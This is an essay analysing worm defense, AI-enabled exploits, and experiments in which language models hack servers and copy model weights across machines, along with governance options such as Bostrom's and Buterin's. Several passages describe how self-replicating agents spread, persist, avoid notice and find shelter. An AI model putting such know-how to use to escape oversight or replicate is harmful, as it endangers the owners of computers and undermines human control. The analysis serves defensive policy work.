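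Clean-up is mostly a summation good. A million infected machines can send about a tenth as much spam or attack traffic as 10 million, and a country with a twentieth of the infected machines accounts for about a twentieth of that traffic. A country that neglects clean-up leaves its own share in place but doesn't undo the clean-up elsewhere, provided the cleaned machines also get the patch.

### Why amateurs stopped writing big worms

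Halstead and Righetti examine a list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. Thirteen appeared by 2004, and hobbyists or lone professionals probably wrote most of those whose origin is known. The four later worms came from criminal groups or states. The list's damage figures are unreliable, but its infection counts support the trend.

Most of the early worms spread by email and needed someone to open an attachment. From 2003 Microsoft added filters that caught more than 90 percent of spam, and it began releasing patches on a regular schedule. The next year it made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5 to 90 percent. Malware also began to take more work to write. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million machines in 2000, took an estimated two weeks of one person's time. Between 2000 and 2018, the average for a sample of malware rose from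 about one month to ten.

A single supplier changed a default setting, which protected even the least careful users without anyone persuading millions of owners to take more care. Vaccination has no equivalent of this. The change also explains why defense against worms improved so much, even though patching seems to require everyone with a computer to cooperate.

A change in motives may have contributed. As hacking became a business, criminals had more reason to avoid the kind of attention that the huge Conficker worm brought its owners. But many hobbyists remain, and Halstead and Righetti think it almost certain that at least one of them would launch a destructive worm in a given year if able to.

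### Exploits as the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti think such hobbyists lack an "elite exploit". This is code that can break in over a network, without the victim doing anything, through software used on more than 10 million systems, and gain at least an administrator's control. The US National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year developing one, while the destructive part of a worm sells for about $1,000. The only two major worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. Both appeared within about two and a half months of a public leak of the agency's exploits.

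The leak is also some evidence against this view. For several weeks, anyone could download the exploits for free, yet only states used them for worms that destructive. So the remaining steps must have been hard enough to stop most amateurs, at least until owners had installed the patch. Halstead and Righetti accept this but still think finding the exploit is by far the hardest part.

To estimate how much AI could change the danger, they ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, a mix of cybersecurity experts and forecasters with excellent tournament records, and paid them an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 8 experts and 13 forecasters replied, and 4 experts and 13 forecasters replied to a second round that winter. Respondents had to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months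 of full-time work, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With the imagined AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same: forecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected yearly damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: forecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

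The increases are more believable than the totals. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the starting figures for yearly damage implausible, since past worms imply around $1 billion a year. Their own model, which counts only the first major worm, puts the extra damage at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The researchers gave a 4 percent chance that at least one criminal or terrorist group would be willing to launch such a worm in a given year, while the median forecaster gave 90 percent. With so few respondents, one or two different answers could change a median substantially.

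The survey is also out of date on AI. Its median forecasts for when AI would give hackers this ability fell between 2029 and 2032, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. An earlier Claude model had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did it 181 times in 2026. In September the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the security firm Calif Research on WeWorm, a demonstration worm that spreads between phones through WeChat calls, even if nobody answers. Working with AI, the team found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then needed another week to build the worm. For this team, at least, writing the exploit was no longer the slowest step, though less skilled hackers might not have known what to target.

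Varian's model also includes an attacker, and cheaper exploits make the defender worse off. When the defender's cost of effort is lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter attacks. When the attacker's relative cost is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and still faces attacks. AI can also help defenders by finding flaws before software goes on sale and by writing patches faster. It helps less with getting patches installed, so Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise for between two weeks and three months after the release of a more capable model. The effect after that is unclear.

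### Can one large market set the floor?

Product security laws are meant to do for all kinds of devices what Microsoft did for Windows XP. Since April 2024, Britain has banned easily guessable default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, covering most hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based.

The act became law in December 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From December 11, 2027, they may not sell products with known exploitable flaws. They will also have to provide security updates for at least five years in most cases, and install them automatically by default where appropriate. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.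 These requirements are close to Varian's standard of due care, except that a manufacturer can be fined for falling short even if no attack follows.

Whether the standard spreads beyond Europe depends on what it costs to make a second, less secure version. Suppose a company sells 3 million cameras a year in the EU and 7 million elsewhere, and maintaining separate software for the rest of the world would cost it $2 million a year. If leaving out the security features saved 10 cents a camera, the company would save only $700,000, so it would sell the secure version everywhere. If using a cheaper chip saved $1 a camera, it would save $7 million and make two versions. Updates cost almost nothing to copy, so they are the part of the standard most likely to spread.

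Manufacturers that don't sell in Europe can ignore the act. If worm defense were a strict weakest-link good, their devices would cancel the benefit for everyone else. But because patches mainly protect the machines that have them, a minimum standard that covers most devices still prevents most infections.

The act regulates products rather than the people who run them. For example, it does not require website owners to install a fix for PHP. Volunteer projects that give their software away are exempt from most of its duties. The act will also take a long time to reach the oldest and weakest machines. A router that goes on sale before December 2027 is exempt from the main requirements unless its maker substantially changes it later, and its owner may keep using it for another ten years.

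## What is the weakest link for self-replicating AI agents?

The clearest weakest link for self-replicating AI agents is whoever first publishes a capable enough model. One developer in one country can put a model online for anyone in the world to download, and nobody can recall it afterward. Neglected computers are a weaker-link problem, as are companies that rent out computing power and ignore complaints. A single country full of either could keep an outbreak going, but how fast it grew would depend on what the other countries did.

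The evidence comes from tests in which researchers told models to copy a model to other machines and gave them easy targets.

### Copying a model from server to server

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, which are billions of numbers in a very large file. To move to a new computer, an agent has to copy the weights, the software that runs them, and the program that lets the model issue commands. Some developers keep their weights private, while others publish them. Anyone with the right hardware can run a published, or "open-weight", model without the developer's permission.

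In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate steps of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights to it. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat, but could do many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

A year later, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) had models attempt the whole sequence. They told each model to break into a particular server and leave a working copy of a model running there. The model had to find the server's flaw and choose a way in without human help.

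| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Qwen models, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep private, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent between versions released nine months apart. Refusals stopped many runs, but they offer little protection with open-weight models, because anyone can retrain one to stop refusing.

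Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. The target at each step had a different flaw, so the decline may reflect harder targets rather than weaker copies. In a separate run, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. It needed only a reachable server with a flaw, regardless of country. The researchers then stopped the run.

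Whether such an agent would keep spreading depends on its R, the average number of new copies each copy makes. At a success rate of 6 percent, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce one more. If each attempt takes an hour, that is less than a day, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. But the copy would also have to find 17 suitable servers, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

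### A worm that plans its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that could spread even to machines too weak to run an AI model. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. When it took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there. Copies of the worm on ordinary computers and small devices sent queries to those machines and received instructions back.

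The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. They gave it no information about the network's layout or flaws. After seven days the worm had, on average, correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines, and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

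The targets were unusually easy to attack. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and none ran software that actively defends against intruders. The worm also started with the use of GPUs outside the network, which stood in for machines it had already captured. Even so, the worm failed to spread to about 13 of the 33 machines in a week. WannaCry, a conventional worm, reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017.

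Guan and colleagues describe their worm's individual attacks as fragile. It succeeded mostly through persistence, because several copies could keep returning to a difficult machine until one of them got in. The copies also shared the passwords they found, and if one GPU machine stopped responding, they sent their queries to another. If defenders cleaned only some of the machines, the remaining copies could therefore attack the cleaned ones again.

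### Spreading to cheap devices

Servers with powerful GPUs are fairly scarce, and their owners have reason to watch them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether an agent could run on cheap household devices instead. The two Anthropic researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) among them. The model generated 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a thousand-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write.

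People had bought the boxes and set them up, so the boxes showed only that the hardware could run the model. Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately, on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, had to find each device, get in through a debugging port and install a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

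GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because the simulated devices were too small for it. The models small enough for cheap devices made too many mistakes. Three smaller models did not get a single device working in the same test, according to the Taiwanese news report *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？* (林, 2026).

Small models did better when they had to do less. One with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of hardware. 量子位 reports that its success rate at this task rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when each attempt could use notes from earlier ones. Letting it consult a much stronger model did not help, apparently because it couldn't come up with useful questions.

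If models with up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. Agents built on such a model might take days to double in number, but defenders could not stop them by disabling any single machine. Unlike Conficker, they would not need domain names to receive instructions, because they could make their own decisions.

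Newer results are mixed on whether small models are close. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tested whether models could write a program that replicates and whose copies also replicate. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. None of the eighteen smaller or heavily compressed models that the researchers ran on their own computers succeeded, although most of those above 8 billion parameters got only one try. Writing a replicator is a different skill from breaking into computers, so this result does not settle the forecast.

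### How strong is the skeptics' case?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic had set up its tests to succeed, and that nothing in them amounted to hacking, agency or self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects this and similar objections. Kurtzer is largely right about Anthropic's spreading test, in which one model installed a different one through a port that required no login. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. Saxton (2026) quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

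Kurtzer's objection is too strong as a verdict on the whole field. In Palisade's run across four countries, the same model broke into each server, moved its own weights there and started again. The open port also has some basis in reality. 林 cites Unit 42 security researchers, who found that some Android TV boxes ship with this port open. Criminals had already used such ports to install an ordinary malicious program called Kimwolf.

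The objection about agency holds for all three sets of experiments, since the models were following instructions. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. This makes it less likely for now that an agent will escape by its own choice, but does not affect the danger from a person who deliberately launches a self-replicating agent.

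Another weakness is that copying a model's weights creates network traffic that defenders may notice. Qwen3.5-122B's weights fill about 119 gigabytes, which would take around 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. The same transfer can take 15 minutes between well-connected servers, and in a data center it may look routine. Models small enough to fit on a TV box are only a few gigabytes. A box that downloads that much may be streaming a film, but one that uploads it to a stranger's device should look suspicious to an internet provider that checks. Guan and colleagues deliberately did nothing to hide their worm, so their results don't show how well a stealthier one would do.

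Using cheap hardware solves the problem of scarcity but makes the agents much slower. The Kimwolf program infected more than 2 million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. According to 量子位's account of the researchers' estimate, their combined computing power would equal roughly 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which a small company could rent. Such a network would be hard to destroy, but slow and not very capable. When Saxton tried a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls the lights in the house, it switched on a garage light that did not exist.

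Defenders can use AI too, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair flaws. A defender's agent has large advantages because the network's owner can give it passwords, a map of the network and permission to install fixes. It also works as fast as the attack, which people can't do if a new copy appears every 30 to 60 minutes. But someone has to install the agent, and the owner of a forgotten TV box probably won't.

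The tests show that the parts of a replicating agent exist and work together on poorly defended networks. They don't give a usable estimate of its reproduction number (R) on the internet, where most machines are better defended and suitable ones are harder to find. This uncertainty is a reason to look for the weakest links now, while the models still fail at much of the work.

### When one patch is not enough

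A single patch protected a machine from WannaCry's attack, which depended on one flaw in Windows. Agents like the one Guan and colleagues built try something else when an attack fails, so a patch blocks only one of their ways in.

Suppose a machine has five weaknesses, and the agent has an independent 30 percent chance of exploiting each one. It gets in with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. After the owner fixes one weakness, the chance is still 76 percent. If the agent's R was 6 and every owner fixed one weakness, R would fall only to about 5.5. Fixing four of the five weaknesses on every machine would leave R at about 2.2, still enough for an outbreak to grow.

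This weakens the idea of critical coverage, which treats each host as either protected or not. A government could report that 95 percent of its machines had the latest patch and still have little idea how many could resist an agent. It would also be harder to write a minimum standard that an outside reviewer could check.

Some defenses work against many kinds of attack. 林 reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to put systems that don't need to communicate on separate parts of a network, with firewalls between them. If this blocked 90 percent of attempts regardless of the method, it would cut an R of 6 to 0.6 without fixing any of the five weaknesses. Requiring a login for remote control would have stopped GLM-5.2 at the port that Anthropic left open, unless it could find another route.

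Adaptation also has limits. The worm Guan and colleagues built relied on documented flaws and common configuration mistakes, so it might have been unable to infect a well-maintained machine. It looked up public security notices while running and exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. This ability makes the delay between announcing a flaw and installing a patch more dangerous. Exploiting a published flaw is still easier than finding an unknown one, which these experiments did not require.

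### Whoever publishes capable weights

Everyone gets access to a given level of ability when the first developer publishes a model that good, so the access date is exactly the minimum of the developers' publication dates. Suppose four developers plan to publish such a model in 6, 7, 12 and 18 months. If the first agrees to wait until month 18, the world gains only one month, because the second still publishes in month 7. If the first two both wait until month 18, the world gains six months, and if only the last developer delays, it gains none.

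One country that publishes its models is therefore enough to defeat the others' restraint. At today's level of ability, China has already produced published models such as Qwen and GLM, and the American companies Meta and Google have published the Llama and Gemma models in Anthropic's tests. If either country banned publication tomorrow, people could still use the copies they have, so an agreement is now worthwhile only for more capable models.

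Theft can have the same effect as publication, so a developer who keeps weights private also has to guard them well. But the harm from theft may be narrower, since a thief who wants an advantage has reason not to share. A published model is available to every hobbyist and criminal group, and only one of them has to launch an agent. Published weights also help people who study and defend against such agents. Guan and colleagues needed them to run their experiment in isolation.

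The leading companies have meanwhile relaxed their own rules on replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped self-replication from the thresholds that trigger its "ASL-3" safeguards, and that the ability no longer delays a release under OpenAI's policy. Governments that wanted to limit publication would first have to agree on which results are dangerous. The tests so far would not make that easy, because Qwen3.6-27B outperformed a model from the same family more than four times its size.

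*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that might spread without copying the weights of the model they depend on. They would copy only their instructions and supporting files, which are tiny, and keep using a model that a company runs on its own servers. These agents would be much harder to detect, but the company could stop every copy by closing the accounts they use. The weakest link would then be whichever company is slowest to notice or least willing to act.

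### Machines that nobody cleans

An owner who ignores an infected machine does limited damage, unlike a developer who publishes model weights. But many such owners together can keep an agent running indefinitely.

Suppose copies of an agent would double every three days if nobody removed them, in line with Zhou and Freeman's guess of days. Each copy then makes β = ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23, new copies a day, and each lands on a vulnerable machine at random. The owners of 90 percent of these machines remove copies at a rate of one per copy per day, so a copy there survives for a day on average. The owners of the other 10 percent never remove anything. Once the outbreak settles into steady growth, the daily growth rate g satisfies

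0.9β/(g + 1) + 0.1β/g = 1

The first term is the share of copies on machines whose owners clean them, and the second is the share on neglected machines. The solution is g = 0.029, so the number of copies doubles about every 24 days. Around 80 percent of the copies are then on the neglected tenth of the machines.

| What owners do | Time for copies to double |
|---|---|
| Nobody removes copies | 3 days |
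| 90% of machines: removal in a day on average; the rest never | 24 days |
| The same, but removal is ten times as fast | 29 days |
| 95%: removal in a day; the rest never | 47 days |
| 99%: removal in a day; the rest never | 232 days |
| 90%: removal in a day; the rest in 34 days on average | No growth |

Removing copies ten times as fast would help little if only the careful owners did it, because most copies are on machines they don't control. Getting half of the careless owners to clean up helps much more. The careless owners don't have to be as fast as the careful ones, because removing copies after about a month on average would be enough to end the growth. A slow but reliable removal service in the weakest country could therefore stop the growth, even though a perfect service limited to the strongest countries could not.

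If all the neglected machines were in one country, that country alone could keep the agent spreading everywhere. A country with 1 percent of the world's vulnerable machines could do so too, but the doubling time would be about eight months. One country can therefore prevent eradication, but the speed of the outbreak depends on how many machines it neglects and how well other countries defend theirs.

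Slowing the spread is valuable even when defenders can't stop it. Suppose they begin removing copies when 1,000 are spread at random over the machines. Without any removal, the agent would reach a million machines in about 30 days. With 90 percent of the machines under care, the number of copies would first fall below 200 and then take about 300 days to reach a million. That would give software companies roughly nine extra months to fix the flaws the agent uses most, and internet providers the same time to find the neglected machines. Any improvement during those months would slow the spread further.

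The calculation assumes that vulnerable machines are plentiful, that copying and removal rates are constant, and that cleaned machines are as vulnerable as before. The last assumption is too pessimistic if owners also fix the vulnerability that let the agent in, although an adaptive agent might find another. The result depends most on the assumption that copies land on machines at random. If the agent learned to prefer machines that nobody cleans, and half of its copies landed on them, the doubling time would fall from 24 days to about 5. If copies spread mostly within their own country, their numbers could double nearly every three days in a country that neglects cleaning until it ran short of vulnerable machines, while more careful countries would have to keep removing copies that arrived from abroad.

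Conficker's long survival shows that such machines exist. Off-brand TV boxes may be worse, since many never receive a security update and few owners would notice an extra program on one.

### Sellers of computing power who ignore complaints

An agent could also rent machines instead of stealing them. A responsible cloud company would close the agent's account after a complaint, so the agent would look for a seller that ignores complaints.

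Renting machines is expensive for an agent that makes many copies of itself. Air and colleagues put the price of a GPU able to run their smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Ten thousand copies would need at least $240,000 a day, which they would have to earn or steal. Stolen machines cost an attacker nothing, as Guan and colleagues point out, so an agent that is good at breaking in has little reason to rent many. It might still rent a few as a refuge and launch new attacks from them after defenders had cleaned the rest.

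One seller of computing power in one country is enough to shelter self-replicating agents, though only as many copies as it has machines. A single uncooperative domain registry would have been much more dangerous in the Conficker case, because the worm was already on millions of computers and only needed instructions.

No experiment has tested whether an agent could find such a seller and keep paying it. The closest example in *Personality Self-Replicators* is Moltbunker, a proposed service on which an agent could run without any person directly controlling the system. The essay says Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

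A real seller would have weak points because it would need chips, electricity, a network connection and a way to receive payments, and other companies supply most of these. Networks in other countries could also refuse traffic from the seller's machines. That would block attacks from those machines without the seller's cooperation but leave the copies on them running.

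## Can strong defenders make up for weak ones, or is a central authority needed?

A strong country can invent a vaccine or write a patch for the whole world, and it can sometimes clean infected computers it doesn't own. But it can't vaccinate people abroad unless they agree, and deleting programs from foreign computers also raises the question of consent. Weak spots therefore remain, and the danger they pose depends mainly on how much harm one release can do before protection arrives.

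The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some future invention could make worldwide policing necessary. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather spread protection so widely that nobody has to police the world. Barrett's work supports a middle position, in which some shared defenses need strong institutions and others need only an agreement.

### Inventing a vaccine and delivering it

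Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later, and gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December. One working vaccine from any team would have been enough, and several other teams succeeded within months. If ten teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of producing a working vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent.

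In vaccine delivery, by contrast, every step has to work. A person needs a dose, a clinic that can keep it cold, a health worker to give it and enough trust to accept it. If each of these is in place for 80 percent of people, independently of the others, only 41 percent get vaccinated.

By the end of 2021, roughly three quarters of people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The share was just under half in lower-middle-income countries and below a tenth in low-income ones. COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses that year but reached 1 billion only in mid-January 2022. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply. India, home of COVAX's main supplier, also restricted exports from March 2021 to deal with its own epidemic.

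Once doses were plentiful, the other steps held delivery back. Poor countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses in December 2021, according to UNICEF, mostly because the doses would soon expire. Nigeria destroyed about a million expired doses that month. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, about a third of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about four fifths in high-income ones. Demand had also fallen by then. Many people had already had the virus, and their governments had other diseases to deal with.

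Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccination would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries if every one of them had reached COVAX's target of 20 percent coverage by the end of 2021. If they had reached the WHO's target of 40 percent, by their estimate, vaccination would have prevented more than twice as many deaths there as it actually did.

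Donors could have fixed much of this by giving earlier, sending doses with a longer shelf life, and paying for freezers and staff. But they can't supply trust, and a best-shot success in the laboratory doesn't protect people who never get the dose or don't want it.

### Cleaning other people's computers

Software seems to avoid this problem, since a defender can reach a computer on another continent without sending anyone there. The best test so far is the removal of PlugX, a program that gives an intruder remote control of a Windows computer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop one version. That version spread around the world by copying itself onto USB drives.

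In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an abandoned internet address that computers infected with the PlugX malware were still contacting. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that over six months, connections came from 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 active on a given day. PlugX did little to check who sent its commands, so whoever held the address, including a criminal who paid the same $7, could control the machines.

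PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia's server could trigger it by sending the same reply to every machine, but infected USB drives stayed infected. A second method also cleaned any drive that was plugged in at the time, but it required running new code on the owner's computer and moving files on the drive. The campaign mostly used the simpler command. Neither method could reach unplugged drives or offline computers, so a cleaned machine could be reinfected.

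Sekoia could probably have sent the command to every infected machine that called in. SecurityWeek's *Self spreading PlugX USB drive malware plagues over 90k IP addresses* reports that Sekoia instead asked the authorities in each affected country to decide, because of the legal implications. Sekoia then built a website where officials could select networks in their own country for cleaning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* gives the results.

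| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Infections seen | more than 170 |
| Asked for data on infected networks | 34 |
| Expressed interest in cleaning them | 22 |
| Carried it out | 10 |

The Paris prosecutor's office and a cyber unit of the French gendarmerie supervised the work, which sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses. In the United States, the FBI first tested the command to make sure it did not affect anything else on a computer or collect its contents. A federal court in Pennsylvania then issued nine warrants, beginning in August 2024, that allowed the FBI to delete PlugX without the owners' permission. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Most of the owners did not know their computers were infected, and the FBI notified them through their internet providers.

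Those warrants covered only computers in the United States. Adding all the American machines to the French total gives fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the number of addresses active on a typical day. (Addresses are a rough guide to the number of machines, since one address can serve a whole office and one laptop can use many.) Nigeria had the most infections, followed by India, China and Iran, according to Candid.Technology's *PlugX malware affects millions of IP address*. The first six countries to benefit, according to SC Magazine's *Joint France Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections*, were France, Portugal, Slovakia, Austria, Croatia and Malta, all members of the European Union.

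There is a decent case for cleaning the remaining machines without asking permission. The command was simple and tested, and whoever next took over the address could control any machine left infected. But a mistake could disable a hospital's computers in a country whose courts had not approved the operation. A government that accepts French police deleting programs in Lagos would also find it harder to object if another country's police did the same in Paris, perhaps as a cover for spying.

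Countries could instead agree in advance to let a trusted team delete certain kinds of malware, with a public log of every command. Of the 34 countries that asked for data, 24 never did any cleaning, which suggests that slow procedures stopped more of them than hostility did. Advance permission would help where procedures are the obstacle, but not in countries that refuse to sign.

PlugX was also unusually easy to remove. Conficker accepted only instructions digitally signed by its author, so the people who blocked its domain names could not order it to delete itself. An AI agent that plans its own attacks may not accept outside commands.

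### Bostrom's argument for policing

Since helpers need permission, a government that refuses it can leave a weak spot unprotected. This was tolerable for PlugX. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if such a refusal were intolerable.

Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. He hypothesizes that at some level of technology devastation becomes almost certain, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop a small group from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes governments cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use a destructive invention.

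The economist Robin Hanson quotes an example from Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that a nuclear bomb can be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to ban nuclear physics or confiscate all the glass, but the bombings might continue until nobody could find the parts in the ruins.

If many people could each release a replicator that killed billions, preventing releases would be an extreme weakest-link problem. Suppose a million people could start such a pandemic, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing it. The chance of at least one such pandemic in a year would be 63 percent. If police everywhere stopped 99.9 percent of attempts, the risk over fifty years would be about 5 percent. If 5 percent of those people lived in countries where police stopped no attempts, the fifty-year risk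 would be 92 percent. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with stronger global governance, because excellent policing in most countries would not be enough.

Policing this well might require watching nearly everyone. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everybody would wear around the neck. In a world with one real attacker a year, a system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand annually would accuse about 8 million innocent people.

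A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, objects that critics sometimes misread his paper as a call to build this system now. Bostrom claims that mass surveillance would be necessary only if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. He thinks the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance and global governance in general, but that the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true. The argument is therefore much weaker for anyone who considers such an invention unlikely.

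### When the authority is the danger

An authority strong enough to stop every attacker could also suppress all its opponents. Suppose it cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If it had more than a 0.9 percent yearly chance of turning into a tyranny just as bad, the world would be safer without it. Nobody can estimate either the reduction in risk or the chance of tyranny well. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny, and a defender of a central authority can add that people have overthrown bad governments but cannot bring back the dead. But a government that could watch every home would be far harder to overthrow than any in the past.

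Even an honest central authority can make the same mistake everywhere at once. In the 2016 polio vaccine switch, more than 150 countries followed the same flawed plan at almost the same time. If they had switched at different times, later countries could have learned from earlier ones, although staggering the switch had its own risks.

Creating a central authority would need the consent of the countries least willing to give it. In 1946, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed one for nuclear technology that would have had exclusive control of everything from uranium to power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted their motives and rejected the plan (Chesterman, 2021, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*).

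A more modest arrangement began in 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with countries that gave up seeking a bomb. Four years later, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote peaceful uses and check for military ones. Only a handful of states have nuclear weapons today. The bargain combined technology transfer with verification and did not require a world police force. Copying it for replicators would be difficult because a pathogen can be stored in a freezer and an AI model's weights on a disk, while enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can visit.

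### Buterin's argument for protection

Buterin shares Bostrom's worry about dangerous technology but distrusts his remedy. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) restates a philosophy of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up defensive technologies more than harmful ones. For pathogens, this could mean cleaner indoor air, cheap tests and vaccines that many factories can make. For computers, it could mean software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws.

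The strongest argument for this kind of protection is that it is useful even if no black ball exists. Clean air reduces flu every winter, and it works without anyone having to identify an attacker or trust a distant official. Buterin also thinks that easily defended places tend to have freer governments. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he contrasts trading powers on islands with the Mongolian steppe, where the choice was to conquer or be conquered. The historical pattern is loose, since Japan in the 1930s was an island country without a free government. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that people who feel unable to protect themselves are more willing to give a ruler unusual powers.

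Bostrom would reply that defense doesn't always win. If a nuclear bomb could be made from a battery, air filters wouldn't protect against it, and choosing to develop defenses first doesn't guarantee that they will exist in time. Like Buterin, he favors developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and he argued for this long before Buterin did, but they disagree about whether it will be enough.

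Buterin's approach also has a weakest-link problem. Rich offices will install air filters before crowded schools in poor countries do, and Buterin accepts that the pursuit of profit won't pay for all the defenses the world needs. Someone else has to pay for them in the weakest places, which again requires transfers and a decision about who funds them. He doesn't reject central control completely. As a last resort, he has suggested building large AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies approve their use every week. The approval would cover all such chips or none, so no government could use it to switch off only its rivals' chips.

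### Barrett's position between them

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett starts from what each country would do on its own. A big country threatened by an asteroid would pay to deflect it even if no one else helped, and that would protect the others too. Such a best-shot good may need no treaty. Technical standards need only an agreement, because once most countries adopt a standard, the rest want to as well. Eradicating a disease can be equally easy or can require payments, depending on whether the last country would eliminate the disease unprompted. Getting countries to give up something that benefits them, such as testing nuclear weapons, is harder and usually needs enforcement.

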